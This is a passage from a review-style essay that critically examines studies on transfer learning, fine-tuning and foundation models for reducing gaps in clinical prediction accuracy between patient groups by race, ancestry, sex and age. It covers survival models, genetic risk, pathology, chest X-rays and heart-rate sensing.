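Adaptation makes sense if the groups share most of the pattern and the small group has enough patients to correct the rest. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts*, express this as an equation for the Cox model, a standard method for predicting how soon an event such as a stroke will occur:

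small group's coefficients = large group's coefficients + correction.

The coefficients are the model's weights for risk factors such as age. The researchers estimate these coefficients from the large group and hold them fixed. They then estimate a correction from the small group, with a penalty that discourages large corrections.

A single coefficient shows what the penalty does. Suppose the small group's own data estimate the coefficient with variance v. The large group's data pin down its own value almost exactly, but that value differs from the small group's true one by d. If the adapted model gives weight w to the small group's estimate and 1 − w to the large group's value, its expected squared error is

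w²v + (1 − w)²d².

The table shows this error for v = 0.16.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group's data only (w = 1) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Large group's value, unchanged (w = 0) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| Halfway (w = 0.5) | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| Best possible weight, d²/(d² + v) | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.128 |

With the best weight, the adapted model beats both alternatives at every value of d. But the best weight depends on d, which the developer doesn't know. A weight of one half cuts the error by half when d is 0.4 but does worse than using the small group's data alone when d is 0.8.

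Yu and colleagues set the penalty by cross-validation among the small group's patients. They adapted models from 150,093 White participants in UK Biobank to 2,534 Asian participants, for nine outcomes such as diabetes and stroke. They measured performance with the concordance index, the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event first. The average was 0.766 for the adapted models and 0.733 for models fitted to the Asian participants alone. Among 672 Asian intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, the corresponding averages were 0.658 and 0.628. The researchers tested only how well the models ranked patients by risk, so the predicted risks may still need recalibrating.

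### Cancer prognosis in 224 tasks

Gao and Cui (2020) ran the best-known test of the three schemes. Of the 447 prediction tasks that had enough patients, they kept the 224 in which a shared model reached an AUROC above 0.65 for all patients together. African Americans made up 12% of the patients in the median task. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 224 tasks.

| | European American patients | African American patients |
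|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Separate models | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| European American model, adapted | not applicable | 0.69 |

Separate models were much worse than the shared model for African Americans and slightly worse for European Americans. Adaptation raised the AUROC for African Americans by 0.11 over the separate model but by only 0.02 over the shared one, closing about a third of the shared model's gap of 0.06. The pattern was the same in two other tasks, one with East Asian American patients with stomach cancer and one with African American patients from a different blood cancer dataset.

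Gao and Cui report a larger effect because they define the gap differently. They average the scores of the shared and separate models for each group and compare the averages. The table's figures give 0.72 for European Americans and 0.625 for African Americans, a gap of 0.095, which adaptation appears to cut to 0.03. But an adapted model that scored 0.67, no better than the shared one, would still appear to cut the gap to 0.05. In 125 of the 142 tasks with a gap above 0.05 by this measure, adaptation narrowed it. Much of that success comes from including the weak separate models in the baseline.

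Even the gain of 0.02 is uncertain, because the study's design favoured adaptation. For each task, the researchers tried all three adaptation methods and reported the best AUROC. If three equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the three would look about 0.017 better than it was. The adapted models also started from all the European American patients, whereas the shared models trained on only two-thirds of them and left the rest for testing.

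Some tasks had tiny test groups. Gao and Cui required only five African American patients in each outcome class and tested on a third of the data at a time, so a test set could contain just two from each class. Two patients with the outcome and two without form four pairs, so without ties the AUROC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The researchers averaged results over 20 random splits, which reduces the effect of chance in any one split but adds no patients. The 224 tasks also reuse many of the same people with different outcomes and time limits, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

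### Four simulations

Gao and Cui simulated patients with 200 measurements each. They based the first simulation on a real cancer task with 218 European American and 43 African American patients. Between the two groups, 20 measurements differed in average level and 74 had opposite effects on the outcome. The other simulations removed the difference in group size, the difference in data, or both. Gao and Cui counted an AUROC difference of more than 0.05 as a gap.

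| Patients in each group | Do the groups' data differ? | Gap with a shared model? | Gap with separate models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 and 43 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 218 and 43 | No | No | Yes |
| 260 and 260 | Yes | No | No |
| 260 and 260 | No | No | No |

Separate models had a gap whenever one group was small, even if the groups were otherwise identical, because 43 patients were too few to learn from. Making the groups the same size removed the gap under both schemes, even when more than a third of the measurements worked in opposite directions. When the groups are the same size, neither dominates the training of a shared model, so any compromise between their patterns worsens predictions about equally for both. A model can therefore perform poorly for both groups without showing a gap.

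Gao and Cui's conclusion that gaps would disappear completely if groups had equal amounts of data is too strong for real patients, because gaps often remained in experiments with equal numbers from each group. In the simulations, the measurements fully determined every outcome and all the labels were correct, so neither group was harder to predict. The simulations also increased the small group from 43 to 260 different people, which requires recruitment rather than resampling.

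### Genetic risk of disease

Gao and Cui (2024) repeated the comparison on larger datasets in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*. The smaller groups had between 1,503 and 3,248 people, with a tenth held out for testing. The models predicted who had a disease from genetic variants and a few other facts, such as age and smoking. The table gives the AUROC for neural networks.

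| | Lung cancer, East Asian | Prostate cancer, African American | Alzheimer's, Latin American | Alzheimer's, African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, European patients | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Shared model, smaller group | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Separate model, smaller group | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| European model, unchanged | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| European model, adapted | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

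Adaptation gave the best result for the smaller group in all four datasets, and its gains over the shared model, from 0.03 to 0.13, were larger than in the cancer study. For prostate cancer, it almost closed the gap. In the Alzheimer's data, the AUROC after adaptation was 0.60, still only slightly better than chance. Gao and Cui call the method a Pareto improvement because it helps the smaller group without harming European patients, who keep their own model.

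The same procedure did not work with logistic regression, where adapted models scored between 0.03 lower and 0.02 higher than shared ones. Gao and Cui say this is because linear models cannot represent interactions between genes. But Yu and colleagues' Cox model is also linear in its risk factors, and adapting it improved on the small group's own model. The difference may be the number of coefficients to correct, since each of Gao and Cui's lung and prostate cancer models used at least 500 genetic variants.

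Polygenic risk scores, a simpler way to predict disease from genes, add up the effects of many variants, each weighted by its association with the disease. The weights come from studies in which most participants have European ancestry. On average, the scores are about 78% less accurate in people of African ancestry than in Europeans and 40% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry, according to figures cited in *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

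In *PTL-PRS*, Cho and Lee (2025) started with the weights from a European score for severe COVID-19 and adjusted them in small steps to fit results from other ancestries. The share of variation that the score explained rose by a relative 6.0% for African, 4.4% for East Asian and 3.8% for South Asian ancestry. For South Asian ancestry, most of the 30 random splits of the data showed no improvement. These gains are small compared with the original loss. For example, a relative gain of 6% would raise a score that has lost 78% of its accuracy from 22% of the European level to about 23%.

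### Glucose, heart disease and dementia

Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, studied 101 White and 104 Black people with type 1 diabetes who wore glucose sensors. For each person, they trained networks to predict glucose an hour ahead, using groups of 100 other participants in eleven racial mixes. They then fine-tuned each network on the person's own data and tested it on that person's final week of data.

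Before fine-tuning, the racial mix of the training data had a small effect on error. As the training data went from all Black to all White participants, the typical error fell from 2.04 to 2.01 mmol/L for White participants and rose from 2.05 to 2.06 for Black participants. The two trends differed by 0.04 mmol/L, which was statistically significant. After fine-tuning, the difference between the trends was 0.02 mmol/L and not significant, and the error for Black participants was 2.00 at every mix.

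The result favours transfer learning, but there was almost no gap to close. The uncertainty ranges for the two differences also overlap, so the study does not show that fine-tuning reduced the effect of the mix. Age mattered far more, with errors 0.41 mmol/L higher for children than for adults even after fine-tuning. Networks trained only on a person's own data did worst, with errors of 2.54 for White and 2.63 for Black participants, compared with 2.45 and 2.41 from assuming that glucose would stay the same.

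*Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Bone and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with resampling and with separate models. Its heart disease data covered only 304 people, 97 of them women. The table shows accuracy by sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 78% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned for each group | 80% | 84% |
| Resampling | 83% | 86% |
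| Separate models | 81% | 75% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap mostly by making predictions worse for women, who had started with better predictions than men despite being the smaller group. Resampling was more accurate than fine-tuning for both sexes. The test set contained only about 20 women, so the fall from 95% to 84% represents about two people.

The researchers also predicted dementia in synthetic records based on financial and Medicare data. White people made up about 80% of the records, and each of the smallest groups made up less than 1%. The table shows sensitivity.

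| | One model | Resampling | Separate models | Fine-tuned for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 26% | 39% | 50% | 54% |
| Asian | 9% | 30% | 30% | 52% |
| Native American | 31% | 35% | 31% | 51% |

Fine-tuning clearly did best here and improved sensitivity for every group. Resampling repeated the same few people, and the separate models for the smallest groups had too little data. When Wang and colleagues generated data for equal numbers of people of each race, all the methods were about equally fair, as in Gao and Cui's simulations.

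Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the dementia task, because a model that never predicted dementia would be more accurate overall than any of these models. The data are also synthetic, so the results depend on how well the generator reproduced the real differences between racial groups.

### Skin images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, collected photographs of skin lesions on diverse skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The AUROC of leading models was 29% to 40% lower on these images than in the models' original tests. Training methods designed to protect the worst-served group could not correct the problem without diverse training images.

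The final image set in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022) had 656 images. The journal version reports that fine-tuning the models on these images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. It also reports that dermatologists, who often label training images, did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Some of the labels used to train other models may therefore be wrong more often for dark skin.

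The result shows that a few hundred well-labelled images can correct a large model, but 656 images are too few to tell how it would perform in other clinics. The gap persists in the wider field, where a 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, cites the fine-tuning result as support for designing datasets deliberately, but adds that balancing patient groups does not by itself remove bias. Camera type, the mix of diseases and the way doctors confirm a diagnosis also matter.

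### When borrowing does harm

Negative transfer means that knowledge from the large group makes predictions for the small group worse than they would be with the small group's data alone. It happens when the two groups' patterns conflict and a developer relies too heavily on the large group's pattern, as in the last column of the coefficient example.

Gao and Cui (2024) tested this on simulated people of African and European ancestry, varying how strongly the genetic effects in the two groups correlated. The table shows the AUROC for people of African ancestry.

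| | Correlation 0.54 | Correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, African data only | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, European data only | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Neural network, adapted | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, African data only | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, adapted | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The adapted neural network benefited from European data even at the lower correlation. The adapted logistic model did not, and at a correlation of 0.36 it performed 0.09 worse than a model trained without European data. Adaptation can therefore hurt performance even when the developer has data from 2,000 people in the small group to correct the model.

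Yu and colleagues found similar harm in real patients. Pooling the two groups, or using the White patients' model unchanged, was competitive for some diseases but did worse than a model trained only on the small group for others, including type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank. Their method avoided most of this harm but did not improve stroke predictions in intensive care, perhaps because few Asian patients had strokes.

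Developers can guard against harmful adaptation by comparing the adapted model with the shared and separate ones on held-out patients from the small group and keeping whichever does best. Yu and colleagues recommend testing whether a model transfers instead of assuming that it does. But if the small group has only a few dozen people, there may be too few to tell a harmful adaptation from a helpful one.

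### Outcomes from the small group

Ordinary fine-tuning needs patients in the small group with recorded outcomes, and it works better with more of them. In the glucose study, each additional 1,000 measurements from a person reduced the prediction error for that person by about 0.11 mmol/L.

Cho and Lee used only published summary statistics, so they needed no individual records from the small groups. Wei, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations*, took a similar approach to complications of pregnancy and birth. They trained a network on data from women in India and Pakistan, adapted it to women in Kenya, Zambia and Ghana, and then repeated the experiment in the other direction.

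Instead of African outcomes, the researchers used a simple formula, of the kind medical journals publish, that related risk factors to outcomes in Africa. They applied it to the Asian women to estimate each woman's risk if the African pattern held for her, then fine-tuned the network on these estimates. They froze the layers that track repeated measurements, such as haemoglobin, and retrained those that handle fixed facts, such as medical history.

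The AUROC improved for all six outcomes in both directions. The table shows two of them.

| | Original network | Adapted network | Formula alone | Network trained on the target region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stillbirth, Asia to Africa | 0.738 | 0.879 | 0.831 | 0.961 |
| Newborn death, Asia to Africa | 0.585 | 0.665 | 0.619 | 0.666 |
| Stillbirth, Africa to Asia | 0.946 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
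| Newborn death, Africa to Asia | 0.693 | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.878 |

For these outcomes, the formula accounted for most of the gain when the target was Asia, so a clinic there could have used the formula without the network. In Africa the adapted network did better than the formula. The test was also easy, because the researchers fitted the formula to three-quarters of the target region's own patients instead of taking it from a journal. Both regions also followed the same study protocol, which would rarely be true of published results. The gains shrank but remained when the researchers deliberately reversed 10% of the outcomes used to fit the formula.

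Another approach uses no outcomes from the small group. Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Transport-based transfer learning on Electronic Health Records*, move each small-group patient's record to the position of similar patients in the large group and then apply the large group's model. They proved an upper limit on the resulting error. This limit grows with the distance between the groups and with the difference in the outcomes expected for the same record in each group. The developer cannot measure the difference in expected outcomes without outcomes from the small group, so the method is riskiest when that difference is large.

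Label bias is another risk when recorded outcomes are available, because a model adapted to the small group loses some of the protection that a shared model can get from the large group's correct labels.

### Choosing a model by race or sex

A clinic must record patients' race, ancestry or sex to decide who should get an adapted model. These records may be missing or wrong, some patients belong to more than one group, and the categories are coarse. Yu and colleagues warn against treating "Asian" as a biologically uniform group, and they note that differences between the groups in their study may reflect access to health care or the way hospitals measure patients.

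Some evidence suggests that matching the model to the group matters. In Afrose and colleagues' breast cancer tests, the matching model identified the largest share of deaths in five of six race and age groups. For patients in their forties, it identified 75%, compared with 52% to 58% for the ordinary model and the models for other age groups. Wang and colleagues argue that disease models should include demographic information because the risk of many conditions varies with it. They contrast this with hiring and lending, where the law often forbids using such information.

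Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, found that using group attributes in clinical prediction often fails to improve performance for every group that supplies them. Some patients disclose personal information and get less accurate predictions in return. The researchers propose conditions for fair use that a developer can check by training one additional model and comparing each group's results with and without the group information. For a very small group, this comparison is as uncertain as any other.

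A developer can sometimes do without the group label. Thomsen and colleagues fine-tuned on each person's own glucose readings, so the finished model did not need anyone's race as an input. This works because a sensor produces hundreds of readings a week. It would not work for a cancer prognosis, where each patient has only one outcome.

Wang and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well for groups defined by combinations such as race and sex, and suggest that developers may have to merge similar groups.

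## Foundation models and the balance of the data used to adapt them

Developers pre-train a foundation model on a very large, broad collection of images or records pooled across patient groups, then adapt it to particular tasks. This differs from transfer between patient groups, which uses one group's data to help another. Pre-training usually doesn't require diagnoses, so the collection can include unlabelled images.

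Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OphMAE*, describe a typical example. They trained a network to reconstruct hidden parts of eye scans, using 183,875 pairs of scans from 32,765 patients. To do this well, the network has to learn what retinas usually look like. They then fine-tuned it on labelled scans from other patients for 17 diagnostic tasks.

Developers can fine-tune a whole foundation model, or they can freeze it and train only a small adapter that turns its latent representations into predictions. Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, summarizes each image as 768 numbers, so the simplest adapter for eight labels has only about 6,000 parameters to train.

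### Why foundation models might narrow gaps

If pre-training has already produced useful features, a small group needs only enough labelled patients to connect those features to a diagnosis. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 500, 300 and 100 samples, with ten random draws of each size. In most tasks, the AUROC fell only slightly down to 300 samples, then sharply at 100. With 100 samples, their model had an AUROC of 0.83 for glaucoma, compared with 0.71 for another eye-scan foundation model.

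The researchers drew these samples from all patients together, so the test does not show that 300 samples from a small group are enough for that group. When they compared groups directly, the false-positive rate for glaucoma and two other eye conditions was more than four times as high in patients aged 75 or over as in those aged 45 to 64. Older patients were not scarce, since they supplied 23% of the scans for fine-tuning and testing, compared with 29% for the middle-aged group. All three conditions are more common in old age, so the model probably gives older people higher risk scores, which puts more of the healthy ones above a shared cut-off.

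Adaptation also looks like an easy stage at which to correct the skew. A hospital cannot rebalance another organisation's pre-training collection, but it can choose which of its own patients to use for adaptation. Reweighting should also keep its effect in a small adapter, as it can when a developer retrains only a network's last layer. Earlier results offer modest support. Alloula and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data for two radiology models, which helped when they balanced by view but hardly at all when they balanced by sex or race. Noman and colleagues reduced false alarms by retraining the final part of a mortality model on balanced patients.

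### Better features and racial gaps in pathology

The best evidence that pre-training can narrow gaps comes from pathology. A digitised tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, so developers cut it into small tiles. A pre-trained network, called an encoder, converts each tile into numbers, and a smaller network combines these numbers into a diagnosis. Developers train only the smaller network on the diagnostic task.

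Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, trained pathology models on public collections, including TCGA, in which most patients are White. The models distinguished subtypes of breast cancer and of lung cancer, and predicted whether a brain tumour had a mutation in the IDH1 gene, which affects how the tumour responds to treatment. With common methods, the AUROC was higher for White patients than for Black patients by 3.0 percentage points for breast cancer subtyping, 10.9 for lung cancer subtyping and 16.0 for predicting the IDH1 mutation.

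The researchers then changed the encoder. The Mahmood Lab's code for the study, published under the same title, compares one encoder trained on everyday photographs with two trained on tissue slides. Encoders from self-supervised foundation models, which learn from unlabelled images, reduced the differences between groups. They also did better than weaker encoders combined with the usual remedies for bias. One of those remedies, giving more weight to under-represented patients, reduced the gaps "only marginally", according to *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, a press release from the researchers' hospital system, Mass General Brigham.

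This result fits the division of a model's error into bias, variance and noise. Unlike reweighting, which leaves the features unchanged, a better encoder extracts more of the relevant information from a slide. This can lower the error for every group, especially one that the old features described badly.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because the brain tumour collection used for training does not record patients' race, so the researchers could not try reweighting on the task with the largest gap. They also tested the breast and lung models on slides from a hospital system that had not supplied the training slides, so the gaps may partly reflect differences in how hospitals prepare slides or which patients they see. Some of the groups were also small.

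Even the best encoders did not remove the gaps. In December 2025, Harvard Medical School reported that several major pathology models still performed unequally across patients' gender, race and age groups. The researchers developed FAIR-Path, a framework that reduced the differences.

### Foundation models without adaptation

Some foundation models can make diagnoses without further training, so testing them can show what gaps pre-training leaves. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a chest X-ray model on PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The study analyzed the 48 findings that had more than 100 cases and that the model detected with an AUROC of at least 0.7.

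The rate of missed cases differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, it differed by more than 20 points for 45 of them. The individual figures are imprecise. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 cases, so chance alone could easily move it by more than ten points. But chance would not produce such large age differences in nearly every finding. A 2024 workshop version by Yang and colleagues also compared the models with radiologists, and found that the models missed disease more often in marginalised groups, with the highest rates in subgroups such as Black women.

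### The choice of adapter

If pre-training leaves gaps, a better adapter might close them by making more use of the features the frozen network extracts. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* by training three adapters on a frozen Rad-DINO with 332,249 images from MIMIC-CXR. The eight labels they predicted were six diseases or abnormalities, "no finding", and the presence of medical devices.

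The simplest adapter had one linear head per label, each computing a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. The next added a small network before the heads. The largest used attention pooling, which draws on features from four layers of Rad-DINO and learns which parts of the image matter for each label. After training, the researchers also measured how well a new classifier could identify patients' race from each adapter's features. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

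| | Linear heads | Small network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters to train | about 6,000 | 598,280 | 37.8 million |
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Identifying Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |
| Identifying Asian patients | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.943 |

Attention pooling was the most accurate adapter for all eight labels, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. It reduced racial differences for lung lesions but consistently increased them for pneumonia. Only the differences between frontal and side views tended to shrink as the adapters got larger, though this gap grew for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue).

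The amount of racial information also did not predict the gaps in diagnosis. When the researchers pooled different layers of Rad-DINO, the late layers encoded race most strongly (AUROC 0.950 to 0.954 for identifying it) and the early layers most weakly (0.864 to 0.880), but the early layers gave the largest gaps.

This seems to conflict with the tests at other hospitals by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in which models that encoded less demographic information were fairer. But Gupta and colleagues tested on the dataset they had trained on, and Jones and Glocker proved that hiding demographic information cannot help in that setting. Gupta and colleagues also compared AUROCs instead of error rates at one cut-off.

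Gupta and colleagues balanced the groups only in the test set, so their results do not show whether balanced adaptation data would have narrowed the gaps. The results do make an easy correction seem less likely. The most accurate adapter has more than 100 parameters for every training image, so reweighting could lose its effect in it, as it does in other large networks.

### Balanced fine-tuning for heart rate

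Two studies have directly tested balanced fine-tuning of foundation models. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) worked with the optical sensors in smartwatches and hospital monitors, which estimate heart rate from light passing through the skin. They took a model that other researchers had pre-trained on more than 200 million short recordings, mostly from critical care, fine-tuned it on one of three datasets (wrist sensors, smartphone cameras or intensive-care monitors) and tested it on another.

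To balance the sexes, they drew men and women equally often during fine-tuning. They call this weighting, but it amounts to oversampling. For the smallest version of the model, the table shows the average error in beats per minute and the gap between men's and women's errors. It also shows the gap for the largest version without balancing.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Error, ordinary | Error, balanced | Gap, ordinary | Gap, balanced | Gap, largest model |
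|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | Smartphone | 19.23 | 13.44 | 2.36 | 1.30 | 2.64 |
| Wrist | Intensive care | 24.74 | 22.72 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Smartphone | Wrist | 17.62 | 17.65 | 6.99 | 6.86 | 6.71 |
| Smartphone | Intensive care | 24.74 | 24.62 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Intensive care | Smartphone | 18.68 | 29.64 | 4.93 | 3.76 | 2.65 |
| Intensive care | Wrist | 34.95 | 25.24 | 6.75 | 7.59 | 7.57 |

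In Panchumarthi and colleagues' results, balancing narrowed the gap in three of the six transfers, once by a trivial amount and once while the error rose by more than half. These results do not support their conclusion that balancing and two other remedies consistently narrowed the gaps.

Most of the changes probably have little to do with balance. Women already supplied 54% of the wrist samples and 51% of the smartphone samples, so drawing the sexes equally often barely changed the mix. That small change cannot plausibly explain why the error fell from 19.23 to 13.44 in the first row. The ordinary model's uncertainty range in that row was 12.6 to 25.9, so the improvement may be chance. Only the intensive-care data, with 62% women, had much imbalance, and balancing them narrowed one gap and widened the other.

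Group DRO, one of the other two remedies, clearly levelled down when the researchers fine-tuned on intensive-care data and tested on smartphones. It cut the gap between women's and men's errors from 4.93 to 2.03, but the average error nearly doubled, from 18.68 to 37.02. In the transfer from smartphones to intensive care, the gap grew from 0.85 to 1.90, although the errors fell by about four beats per minute for women and five for men.

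None of these transferred models was accurate enough for the gaps to matter much in practice. On the kind of data used to fine-tune it, the model had an error of only 4 to 10 beats per minute. In the smartphone data, about half of the heart rates lay within ten beats of 77, so guessing 77 for everyone would probably have beaten most of the transferred models. The study also covered only sex, though skin tone is the more obvious concern for such a sensor, as it is for the pulse oximeter.

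### Balanced fine-tuning for X-ray reports

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, tested balancing on a harder task, in which the model writes a radiologist's description of a chest X-ray. They combined a language model with an image encoder pre-trained on more than 15 million image-text pairs. They fine-tuned small sets of parameters added to the language model and froze the rest of it.

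The FairLLaVA paper balanced age, sex and race together, once by resampling the reports and once by reweighting their errors. Its own method, FairLLaVA, instead adds a penalty that discourages the model from encoding age, sex and race in its internal features. The comparison model is LLaVA-Rad, an existing report-writing model of the same general kind. The table uses the GREEN score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on clinically significant errors in the report. A gap is the difference between the best- and worst-served groups.

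| | MIMIC-CXR, all patients | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | PadChest, all patients | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 39.8 | 31.5 | 4.8 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 0.04 | 37.8 | 33.5 | 6.4 |
| Resampling | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 38.7 | 32.9 | 6.0 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 40.0 | 30.5 | 4.6 |

On MIMIC-CXR, reweighting narrowed all three gaps but made the reports about a third worse overall. Resampling kept most of the reports' quality but nearly doubled the racial gap. On PadChest, both methods made the reports slightly worse and widened the two gaps. FairLLaVA did better than either method on most of these measures, though its racial gap on MIMIC-CXR was larger than LLaVA-Rad's.

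A likely reason is that the models did not perform best on the groups with the most data. White patients are the largest group in MIMIC-CXR, but no model in the study wrote its best reports for them. Reports for Black patients were almost always the best, although they had less than half as many examples. In PadChest, patients over 65 were by far the largest group but never had the highest score. Balancing by race therefore reduced the emphasis on White patients, whose reports were already worse than another group's.

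Small test groups add uncertainty. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 1,381 reports for White patients but only 77 for Asian and 51 for Hispanic patients. The gap between the best and worst groups tends to depend on whichever small group happened to score unusually high or low. The researchers acknowledge that the gaps have large margins of error.

Their summary measure is also unreliable because it depends on the scale used for the scores. It divides the overall score by 1 plus the gap, so a model needs both good reports and a small gap to score well. For the sex gap on MIMIC-CXR, reweighting gets 24.38 / 1.04 = 23.4 and LLaVA-Rad gets 35.82 / 3.29 = 10.9, even though LLaVA-Rad's reports are much better. If the same GREEN scores ran from 0 to 1, reweighting would get 0.24 and LLaVA-Rad 0.35, which reverses the ranking. The separate gaps and overall scores are therefore a better guide.

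### Larger models and wider gaps

Panchumarthi and colleagues also compared versions of their heart-rate model with 19 million to 1 billion parameters. They write that scaling "consistently exacerbated demographic disparities", but in the table above, the largest model has a wider gap than the smallest in three transfers and a narrower gap in the other three. Most of the gaps changed by less than one beat per minute. The largest change was in the transfer from intensive care to smartphones, where the gap narrowed from 4.93 to 2.65 and the model's average error also fell.

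Intermediate sizes did not follow a trend either. In the transfer from intensive care to wrist sensors, a version with 345 million parameters had both the lowest error (29.52) and the widest gap (8.85). Results varied considerably between training runs in some transfers, so the figures for a single size are not very reliable.

Bhosale and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence in the other direction. They tested 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text. The larger version wrote slightly better reports, and its gaps in the GREEN score were wider in four of the five comparisons of age, sex and race across the two datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, for example, the racial gap was 4.7 points for the larger version and 3.0 for the smaller. However, both versions scored far below LLaVA-Rad overall, and models that score poorly for every group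 tend to have small gaps because there is little room for scores to differ.

These comparisons vary the size of the model. There is even less evidence on the amount of pre-training data, and the effect of adding more is harder to predict. A larger collection should improve the features for every group, as in the pathology study, but if the mix of patients is the same, the small groups' share does not change. A network pre-trained on ten times as many slides may therefore do better for everyone without narrowing any gap between groups.

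### Demographic information that balancing leaves in place

One argument for balancing the adaptation data is that it might stop a model from using a patient's sex, age or race as a shortcut. However, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that demographic information mostly does not get into the model through the uneven mix of patients, which would make the shortcut harder to prevent by balancing.

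The researchers used 1.3 million tissue slides covering 25 organs, from 257,322 patients of a New York health system. They ran every slide through a frozen pathology foundation model and trained a separate classifier for each organ to predict the patient's sex, age group or recorded race from the resulting features. They trained the classifiers on the original mix of patients, a balanced mix, or small groups with one case from each category. In a stricter version, all the cases in a group also had similar diagnoses. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over organs.

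| Training data | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.828 | 0.662 |
| Balanced by resampling | 0.822 | 0.644 |
| Balanced groups, any diagnosis | 0.702 | 0.607 |
| Balanced groups, similar diagnoses | 0.697 | 0.594 |

Resampling hardly reduced the classifiers' ability to identify patients' sex, race or age. For age, the AUROC fell from 0.733 to 0.726. Training on balanced groups of cases reduced it more, especially for sex, but balance cannot explain the larger drop, since the resampled data were balanced too. The grouped training also differed in other ways, such as adding up the errors of a whole group before each update, and the researchers caution that the comparison reflects these differences. Requiring similar diagnoses within a group lowered the AUROC by only another 0.005 for sex and 0.013 for race.

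In some organs, the strictest training still left a great deal of demographic information, with AUROCs of 0.865 for sex in stomach tissue, 0.816 for age group in breast tissue and 0.728 for race in skin. Plausible sources of the information about race include pigment in the outer skin and differences in how doctors decide whom to biopsy. The researchers did not identify the features responsible, so the information may come from the tissue, from how doctors chose the samples, or from both.

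These figures describe how well a new classifier can recover demographic information. The foundation model was frozen, so none of the training schemes removed anything from it. The study trained no diagnostic models and measured no gaps in diagnosis, so it offers no evidence that balanced groups of cases would make diagnosis fairer or less fair. Gupta and colleagues found the largest gaps with the features that encoded race most weakly, so weaker encoding can't be assumed to make diagnosis fairer. Testing the effect of balancing would require training a diagnostic adapter on the same slides with and without balanced groups, and comparing its missed cases and false alarms for each group of patients.
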